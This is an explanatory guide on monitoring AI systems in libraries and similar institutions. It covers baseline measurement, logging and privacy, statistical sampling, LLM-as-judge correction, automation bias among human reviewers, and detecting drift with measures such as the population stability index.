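The adopter should measure the baseline in the first weeks of use, on its own reference set and live outputs, and note the model version and settings. It shouldn't replace this measurement with the accuracy figure that many suppliers offer, as a well-documented case from US hospitals shows.

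Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

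*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a model developed by Epic on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the university's team found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

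The gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis, not from a miscalculation, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians were already recognising. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the alerts, but the model would have missed even more patients, and the AUC wouldn't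 have changed because it covers all thresholds.

The Michigan figure wouldn't have worked as a baseline elsewhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old version at every site and, this time, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But a hospital still couldn't work out how to use the model from Epic's figure. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had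 to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. The share of correct alerts ranged from 13% to 26%. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

A library faces the same problem with lower stakes. A supplier that says its assistant is 95% accurate may have tested it on other libraries' questions, or counted "please ask a librarian" as a correct answer.

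Once it has a baseline, the institution can set a threshold for action. The example library's committee decides that the system owner must investigate if reviewers find 24 or more errors in a sample of 200 (12%), or any severe error. At 12%, the system would give 160 more wrong answers a week than at adoption. The committee should weigh these consequences and set the threshold before the next results come in.

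### What to log, and for how long

To judge live answers, reviewers at the example library need a log of each question, its answer, the source pages the assistant used, the time and the model version. The systems librarian can also use the log to find every answer that relied on an outdated page. The log doesn't need to include names or card numbers.

A log without names can still identify users, because people put personal details in their questions. In a small town, "My husband was arrested on Friday, can I still use his card?" may be enough to identify someone. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of activity could also identify a user. The ALA's code of ethics promises users confidentiality about the information they seek, which is what a log of questions records. Users who know the library keeps their questions may also avoid asking about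 an illness or a debt.

The ALA recommends that staff put reference interactions into an AI system only if the library has formally approved the system for that use. The approval should cover data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary), limits on how long anyone keeps the data, and restrictions on using them for training. A library should also ask its supplier whether it logs prompts, where it stores them, which subcontractors it uses, and how the library can have data deleted. If the library can't get this information, the ALA advises it to delay, limit, refuse or stop that use.

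Choosing a retention period means weighing privacy against the chance to repair mistakes. If the example library deletes its log after 30 days, it holds about 17,000 questions at any time. If reviewers then discover in June that the page on fines has been wrong since March, the library can't trace the people it misinformed in March and April. If it kept the log for a year, it could trace all of them, but a leak would expose about 208,000 questions. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full log after a month and keep only the samples that reviewers have judged, without personal details. However, reviewers sometimes need those details to tell whether an answer was right.

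Indexing raises fewer privacy problems because the documents are mostly public. The University of Jyväskylä's repository stores Annif's original suggestions, the student's choices and the final headings for each thesis. Suominen and colleagues used these records to show that the final headings had moved closer to the suggestions over successive versions. The suggestions may have improved, or users may have become less critical of them. The next section discusses these two explanations.

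### How many answers to check

A random sample gives every answer the same chance of selection. The first 200 answers on a Monday morning aren't a random sample, and neither are the answers that people complained about.

Suppose the example library's reviewers judge 200 randomly chosen answers and find 16 wrong, which is 8%. Another 200 answers would probably have given a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. For an error share p in a sample of n answers, the simplest formula is:

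p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 8% ± 3.8 points. But the formula is unreliable when errors are few, and with no errors at all it gives an interval of zero width. Wilson's formula is better:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

It gives an interval from about 5% to 12.6%, so the assistant could be giving anywhere from 200 to about 500 wrong answers a week. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that people who monitor AI systems ignore this kind of uncertainty rather than merely undervaluing it.

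Rare errors are even harder to measure. Suppose reviewers find no severe errors in the 200 answers. If the true share were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So reviewers can't rule out a rate of 1.5%, or 60 severe errors a week. (The upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of answers checked.) To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or four a week, they would have to check 3,000 answers without finding a severe error. Using test questions written to provoke severe errors is more efficient.

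The sample size a service needs hardly depends on its total volume, though people often assume the two grow in proportion. The table shows the margin of error at an error rate of 8%, using the simple formula with a correction for total volume.

| Answers checked | Margin if the total is 4,000 | Margin if the total is 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 7.5 points | ± 7.5 points |
| 200 | ± 3.7 points | ± 3.8 points |
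| 800 | ± 1.7 points | ± 1.9 points |

Checking four times as many answers roughly halves the margin, while a hundredfold increase in the total makes almost no difference. This is good news for large libraries and bad news for small ones, which need nearly as many reviewed answers from a much smaller staff. (A later section estimates the hours.)

Sample size also limits how reliably a threshold can detect a decline. If the assistant's true error rate stays at 8%, a sample of 200 will still contain 24 or more errors about 3% of the time, and the owner will investigate needlessly. That false alarm rate is tolerable, but if the true error rate rises to 12%, the sample will reach the threshold only slightly more than half the time. A single sample can easily miss a real decline, which is one reason to repeat the measurement.

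### When a large sample misleads

The German National Library has published an unusually full evaluation of how well its software assigns subject categories. Poley and colleagues tested the current model for German-language publications on 29,872 full texts and got an average F1 of 0.774. Each publication gets one category, so roughly 77% were put in the right one. The library began using the model in August 2023 and had categorised 58,828 digital publications with it by March 2024.

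The library checked the live results using 6,571 publications whose printed editions librarians had already categorised. The software's category matched the librarian's for 5,289 of them, or 80.49%.

With 6,571 publications, the 95% interval is very narrow, from about 79.5% to 81.4%. It doesn't apply to all 58,828, because the 6,571 were not a random sample. Works that also appear in print probably include more books from established publishers and fewer articles or theses. If the software was right for only 70% of the other 52,257 publications, that would add about 36,580 correct categories to the 5,289, and the total would be 71%. If it was right for 90% of them, the total would be 89%. Both totals fall outside the interval, which accounts for chance variation in random sampling but not for how the library obtained its sample.

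Poley and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which publications have a librarian's category, and advise repeating the evaluation over a long period. Repetition won't help much if the works without a printed edition are missing every time. It would be better to have librarians categorise 400 randomly chosen publications from that group. If 70% turned out right, the estimate for the whole would be 71%, with a margin of about 4 points. This interval is wider than the published ones, but the estimate would apply to all the publications.

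The average also hides large differences between subjects. The table shows how the F1 scores of the library's 100 subject categories were distributed in live use.

| F1 score | Categories | Publications checked | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 17 | 3,036 | 46.2% |
| 0.70 to below 0.85 | 26 | 2,414 | 36.7% |
| 0.50 to below 0.70 | 33 | 958 | 14.6% |
| Above 0 to below 0.50 | 12 | 156 | 2.4% |
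| 0 | 6 | 7 | 0.1% |
| No publications to check | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Law had an F1 score of 0.95 and medicine 0.85. More than half the categories scored below 0.70, but they had little effect on the average because they made up only 17% of the publications. A reader interested in one of those subjects gets much worse results than the 80.49% suggests. Some of the lowest scores may be due to chance, since the six categories with an F1 of 0 had only seven publications between them.

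*Stratified sampling* deals with this problem. The institution divides the outputs into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by the groups' real sizes. Suppose 400 of the example library's 4,000 weekly questions are in languages other than the city's main one. An ordinary random sample of 200 would include about 20 of them. Instead, the reviewers check 100 answers from each group and find 5 errors in the main language and 35 in the others. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 20%. The overall margin of error widens slightly, from 3.8 points to 4.0, but the margin for the smaller group is about 9 points, compared with about 21 if only 20 answers were checked. The library now has good evidence that people who write in other languages get wrong answers far more often, which the overall rate doesn't show.

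### Getting reviewers to agree

Reviewers should work independently and, where possible, without knowing who or what produced an output. At a 2019 workshop organised by the National Library of Finland, 48 participants, mostly librarians and information specialists, rated the indexing of 50 documents. The documents had more than ten sets of headings each on average, some from people and some from versions of the indexing tool Annif, and the participants didn't know which was which. On a scale of 1 to 5, Annif's best version usually scored around 3. Human indexers scored between 3.5 and 4, with professionals at the top, and people who had used Annif's suggestions came in between.

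The human scores matter as much as Annif's because they show that even professional indexing falls well short of 5. A library that knew only Annif's score might have judged the software too harshly. However, the result describes the software as it was in 2019 and is based on only 50 documents. Adding more raters makes the score for each document more reliable, but doesn't show how other documents would score.

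Simple agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 200 answers, and each marks 16 as wrong. They agree on 10 of these, and each marks 6 that the other accepted. They have given the same verdict on 188 answers, or 94%. But most answers are obviously fine, and two people who marked 8% of answers wrong at random would already agree 85% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

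kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the agreement here is (0.94 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two raters in *Beyond Case Law* reached 0.88, helped by having the official answers in front of them.

The library also needs a rule for disputed answers. *Tiny Moves* (2026) describes a strict one, under which an error counts only if both reviewers flag it independently. The example library's error rate would be 5% under that rule and 11% if one reviewer's objection were enough. Either rule is acceptable, but switching from one to the other would change the error rate sharply even if the quality of the answers stayed the same. It's usually better to have the reviewers discuss disputed cases, bring in a third person if necessary, and add each decision to the written definition.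 Once they agree reliably, it's enough for both to judge a small part of each sample.

### Language models as judges

Human review is slow, so many institutions will be tempted to have a language model, known as an AI judge, grade all 4,000 answers. The error rate of AI judges depends on the task. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that one differed from human labels of hate speech in 12.4% to 13.6% of cases. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models go along with research misconduct, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differed from the majority of three human annotators in 9.2% and 8.5% of cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found error rates of 28% to 36% for nine somewhat older models judging how two sentences relate, a task on which even people often disagree. The example library's assistant is wrong 8% of the time, so a judge with a similar or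 higher error rate can't simply replace the reviewers.

When errors are rare, high overall agreement doesn't show that a judge catches them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI judges on finding faulty items in collections of grammar questions. It notes that a judge that rarely objects will look accurate if most items are sound, even though it misses the faulty ones. Even the best judge tested, a recent Gemini model, had an F1 of only 0.254 on one collection. In the example library, a lenient judge might accept 98% of correct answers but notice only half the wrong ones. If the assistant's true error rate rose to 12%, this judge would report 7.8%, and library staff would think nothing had changed.

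A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A supplier that advertises a judge's "agreement with humans" should therefore say whose scores it used for the comparison.

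Adding more judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation of φ:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 between them are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong in 51 of 1,000 cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern on health questions. When one specialised judge was wrong, three language models repeated its error 55.8% of the time, about twice as often as independent judges would have.

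An institution can correct a judge's estimate if reviewers label some of the same answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

true share correct = (share the judge accepts + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and b the probability that it rejects a wrong one. Both come from the answers the reviewers have labelled. In *Beyond Case Law*, a was 0.85 and b about 0.97. Such a judge would reject about 862 of the example library's 4,000 answers, 310 of them wrong and 552 correct. Counting every rejection as an error would give an error rate of 21.6%. The formula gives (0.784 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.92, which brings the error rate back to 8%.

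The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the reviewers' labels only estimate a and b. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels to get an interval 10 points wide. If the example library's reviewers labelled 200 random answers, the corrected error rate would have a margin of about 6 points. Simply counting the errors in those 200 answers, without the judge, would give a margin of about 4 points. With an error rate of 8%, the judge has to be right about 94% of the time, on both correct and wrong answers, for the corrected rate to be more precise than the simple count. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a collection of users' preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough, although one was on an easier collection.

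*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a different correction, called PPI++. It starts from the reviewers' own result and uses the judge only to check how typical their sample was. Suppose the reviewers find 92% of their 200 answers correct, and the judge accepts 76.0% of those 200 but 78.4% of all 4,000. The sample was apparently a little harder than average, so the method raises the estimate slightly, to about 92.9%. With this judge, the gain is modest, making the 200 labels about as informative as 280 would be without it.

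Reviewers also have to label new answers whenever the supplier changes the model. Fiedler found that the same judge can be good at grading one model's answers and nearly useless on another's. For one judge on a set of biology questions, a + b − 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, where 1 means a perfect judge and 0 a useless one. Reusing old labels in such a case can make the worse model look better, with an interval that makes the result look reliable.

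For a library, an AI judge is probably more useful for finding errors than for counting them. Of the 862 answers that the judge in the example rejects, more than one in three is wrong, compared with one in 12 or 13 among all answers. Reviewers can find faults faster by starting with the rejected answers, but should use their random sample to estimate the error rate. If the judge runs on an outside supplier's servers, the library would be sending every user's question to another company, and the judge would need the same privacy approval as the assistant.

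## Human review of single outputs before use

In review before use, a person accepts, edits or rejects each output before anyone relies on it. A library that samples its system's outputs learns how often they are wrong, but only after the wrong ones have gone out. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call review before use real-time oversight, as distinct from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and then retrain the system or change how staff use it. A reviewer can stop a single bad catalogue heading but may not notice that headings in one subject have been getting worse for months.

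### Accept, edit or reject

At the University of Jyväskylä, a student chooses among the headings Annif suggests for a thesis, and a librarian then makes the final check. The student knows the topic better than the librarian does but usually has no experience of indexing, so the librarian contributes knowledge of the vocabulary. One Finnish librarian interviewed by Schumann and Mergel wanted authors to use the tool because they would see mistakes and gaps immediately. The interviews also include a warning never to give it to beginners. The Jyväskylä workflow can accommodate both views, provided the librarian doesn't assume that the student has already caught the mistakes.

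Librarians who use Finto AI themselves typically read the summary of a work and think about which headings might fit before they ask for suggestions, which usually add nothing new. One interviewee often works without the suggestions, because they are "guesses" and checking the unfamiliar ones takes time. Another comment was that the tool is most useful for material the librarian doesn't know well, like asking a colleague. Mistakes are also hardest to spot in such material.

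The final headings at Jyväskylä may have moved closer to Annif's suggestions because the suggestions have improved, because users have become less critical, or both. To find out, the university could have a librarian index a sample of theses without seeing any suggestions. If the suggestions have improved, the newer ones should match the librarian's headings better than the older ones did. If users have become less critical, they should be accepting more of the suggestions that the librarian would have rejected.

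### What reviewers catch

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Sánchez cautions that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment therefore shows that even experts are susceptible, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice.

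People can also overlook what a machine misses. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An indexer who only checks a list of suggested headings could similarly miss one that was left out.

Training in AI doesn't fully protect reviewers from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers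 planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the problem.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with office work that is closer to what library reviewers do. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and built in the errors. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's definitions. A plausible but wrong subject heading is more like this last kind of error.

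Reviewers can be too suspicious as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and US military cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

Specialists seem less prone to automation bias when the task resembles their real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that found the bias under the same conditions had much weaker evidence. Many of the other participants were crowdworkers with little reason to be careful.

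Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice made an expert abandon a correct judgement. More experienced participants relied on the advice less. The results in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* are even more encouraging. Cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model spotted most of its hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall.

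The Finnish librarians were probably right, then, that reviewers need prior expertise. But the share of errors that people caught or resisted varied enormously between these experiments, and none of them tested subject indexing, so a library has to measure its own rate.

### When better suggestions don't mean fewer errors

Suppose an invented library's reviewers check 1,000 suggested headings, of which 10% are wrong, and catch 70% of the errors. The number of errors that get through is:

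suggestions × share wrong × (1 − share caught) = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 30

The library then installs a better model, and only 5% of its suggestions are wrong. The reviewers come to trust it, pay less attention and catch only 40% of the errors. As a result, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30 wrong headings get through, the same number as before. In the last row of the table, the reviewers also reject 2% of the correct headings.

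| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong suggestions caught | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 18 | 19 |

Staff who count only the errors caught will see the number fall from 70 to 20 and may think the catalogue has improved, but as many wrong headings enter it as before. With the new model, reviewers also remove almost as many correct headings as wrong ones.

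It's uncertain how far reviewers' attention falls as a system improves. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three correct suggestions at the start and others three wrong ones, and this made no difference to how well they checked the next seven. But the task took only about ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a cataloguer who has seen mostly good suggestions for a year.

### Loss of skill

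Reviewers might also get worse at the work if they seldom do it unaided. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced (795) and the three months after (648). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

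The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference doesn't explain the decline. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could have affected how much they found. Detection rates were low even before doctors started using the AI, and there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

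Other studies found no such loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. The doctors' unaided detection didn't decline, and those who were already good at it improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill, and calls the evidence inconsistent.

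Cataloguers may differ from these doctors, who still did the whole examination themselves. The ALA warns that automating a workflow moves most decisions to the end of the task, which can be especially harmful in cataloguing. Someone who only approves headings gets less practice in choosing them. That skill could plausibly fade, but the colonoscopy studies can't show whether it would.

### Green's critique of human oversight

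Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it for government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial tools without fixing them, and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposed instead that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green's observation that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

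*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for oversight to work. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. A librarian who can reject any suggested subject heading but has only 15 seconds for each thesis has the necessary power, but probably not enough knowledge.

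Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including that oversight can introduce new errors and that it creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They think institutions should treat review as one protection among several, assign it explicitly to trained people, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

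These replies describe how oversight could work, but don't show that existing policies meet the conditions. The cardiology trial better answers the claim that people can't do the job, at least for specialists with a suitable task. Green's criticism still applies to an institution that has never measured what its reviewers catch. If a library in that position assures the public that "a librarian checks every record", people may trust the catalogue more than they should. The stakes are lower than in the government decisions Green had in mind, but the same reasoning applies.

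### Making review more reliable

A library can measure reviewers' performance most directly with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that it mixes in with the real suggestions. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Some seeded errors have to be plausible, because Beck and colleagues' results suggest that a test made up of typing mistakes would overstate the catch rate. Someone also has to remove the seeded errors that reviewers miss before those errors reach the catalogue. Several of the experiments above used seeded errors, so the method works for measurement, but they didn't test whether regular seeding keeps people alert. The ALA opposes increased surveillance of staff, so a library should tell reviewers about the practice and use it to judge the workflow, not individuals.

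A library can also hide the suggestions until the reviewer has chosen some headings, much as the Finnish librarians already consider the headings before asking Finto AI. This should make missing headings easier to notice, though it loses much of the time the system saves. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice overturned some correct judgements even though the experts had first judged the images alone. But the study doesn't show whether hiding suggestions helps, because the experts made their first judgements at least two weeks earlier and no comparison group saw the advice from the start.

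The evidence on whether reviewers do better with more time is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half the images. Under time pressure, participants were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice, but the resulting errors were larger. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy. After they adjusted for other differences between participants, those who took longer missed fewer errors but also "corrected" more suggestions that were right. They had not assigned people to work quickly or slowly, so more careful people may simply have taken longer.

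Rotating unaided work means each reviewer regularly indexes some publications without the system. This would keep reviewers in practice and supply independent headings for comparison. Sánchez proposes similar audits of doctors' unaided competence, but says the audits need testing. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt, since its doctors continued to do examinations without AI after the tool arrived, and their detection rate fell anyway.

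One tested remedy is to show reviewers how reliable each suggestion is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again worked on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score from three other language models for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which part of the display helped. Language models also often make the same mistakes, so in a library a green light may appear beside a wrong heading.

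Beck and colleagues tested two other measures. Half the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, which had no meaningful effect. Half had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They marked fewer suggestions as wrong, so they missed more errors but also made fewer unnecessary changes, and their accuracy was no lower. A library that cares most about catching errors should therefore make rejecting a heading as quick as accepting it. It might also choose reviewers who are somewhat sceptical of AI, since participants with that attitude missed fewer errors.

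### Reviewing everything, or automating and sampling

Full review makes sense when errors are serious or hard to reverse and there are few enough outputs to check. In the invented case above, checking 1,000 headings at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. That is less than five minutes of checking for each error caught with the old model, and about 17 minutes with the new one. The time would be well spent on catching an error that could cost a reader money, but less so on a slightly broad heading on a journal article, which the library can still correct later.

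The case for automating the work and checking only a sample is strongest when the volume is enormous and the alternative is no service. At the German National Library, spending even a minute checking EMa's output for each publication would take more than a dozen full-time staff. Human review also doesn't always improve the result. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small and used written cases and a model that is now old, but it suggests that people who can't tell when a system is right may add little by reviewing its output.

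The National Library of Finland started with human review and is now testing Annif without it. *Recommendations for the AI Implementation in Libraries* (Mergel, Kühler and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 national libraries, found that some that had started with full automation were reconsidering it for certain uses. One interviewee said that fully automated processes "do not deliver the results that we would like" and that feedback from human evaluation mattered more.

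A library can also divide the work by risk. A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, is a precedent for using AI to reduce human checking without ending it. Among about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, from two human readings per examination to about 1.1. Librarians could similarly check every catalogue heading on local history and sensitive topics, but only a random sample of the rest.

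The example library can't review every answer its assistant gives. At two minutes each, 4,000 answers a week would take 133 hours to review, and people would have to wait for replies to simple questions. If 200 of the questions concern fines, legal rights or personal data, checking only those answers would take less than seven hours a week. However, the assistant might miss some of these questions and answer them without review, so the reviewers' random sample should include unreviewed answers too.

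## Detecting change over time

Suppose reviewers at the example library check 200 answers this week and find 21 errors, or 10.5%, compared with a baseline of 8%. The assistant may have got worse, but even if nothing had changed, about 12% of weeks would produce a sample at least this bad. To tell the difference, the library has to combine results from many weeks. It can also use software to track users' questions and the assistant's answers every day, without a reviewer.

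### What inputs, outputs and errors can show

Half of the example library's questions are about the catalogue, 30% are about opening hours and 20% are about benefit forms. The assistant gets 20% of the form questions wrong and 5% of the others, for an overall error rate of 8%.

If more people start asking about forms, the assistant gets more of the questions it is bad at, although the correct answer to each question stays the same. Statisticians call this change in the inputs *covariate shift*. In *concept drift*, the correct answer to the same question changes. Suppose 120 questions a week are about Sundays, and the library changes its Sunday hours without updating the page the assistant relies on. The questions and answers look the same as before, but nearly all 120 answers are now wrong instead of about six, and the overall error rate rises to almost 11%.

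*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, *label shift*, in which some outcomes become more common but each still looks the same. Flu, for example, is more common in winter, but its cases look the same. The types often occur together, and telling them apart usually requires cases whose correct answers, called labels, are known.

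Changes in outputs can reveal problems that don't show up in the inputs. If the assistant suddenly answers "please ask a librarian" twice as often, the supplier may have changed the model. If EMa assigned far fewer headings per publication than usual, the step that extracts the text might have failed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a similar method for medical images, which uses shifts in the model's predictions to detect changes in how hospitals take the images.

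| What happens at the example library | Inputs | Outputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people ask about benefit forms | Change | Change | Rises |
| Sunday hours change but the source page doesn't | Same | Same | Rises |
| People ask more about opening hours and less about the catalogue | Change | Change | Same |
| A new model sends more questions to staff | Same | Change | Could rise or fall |

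Only the last column shows whether people are getting worse answers. Counting inputs and outputs is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can help reviewers decide where to look.

### The population stability index

Banks have a standard way to measure a shift in inputs, because they can't wait to see whether their borrowers default. The *population stability index* (PSI) divides cases into groups and compares each group's current share with its share at the baseline:

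PSI = sum over all groups of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if no share has changed. Suppose catalogue questions at the example library fall from 50% to 40% and form questions rise from 20% to 30%.

| Type of question | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.80 = 0.022 | 5% |
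| Opening hours | 30% | 30% | 0 | 5% |
| Benefit forms | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.50 = 0.041 | 20% |

The PSI is about 0.06, which is too low to raise an alarm. Under the customary rule reported in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. But the error rate has risen to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, which is 60 more wrong answers a week.

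The index can also trigger an alarm when the error rate has not changed. If catalogue questions fell to 20% and opening hours rose to 60%, the PSI would be 0.48, but the error rate would stay at 8% because the assistant is equally good at both. The index also does not show the direction of a change. It is 0.06 whether form questions rise from 20% to 30% or fall from 30% to 20%, although the fall would reduce errors.

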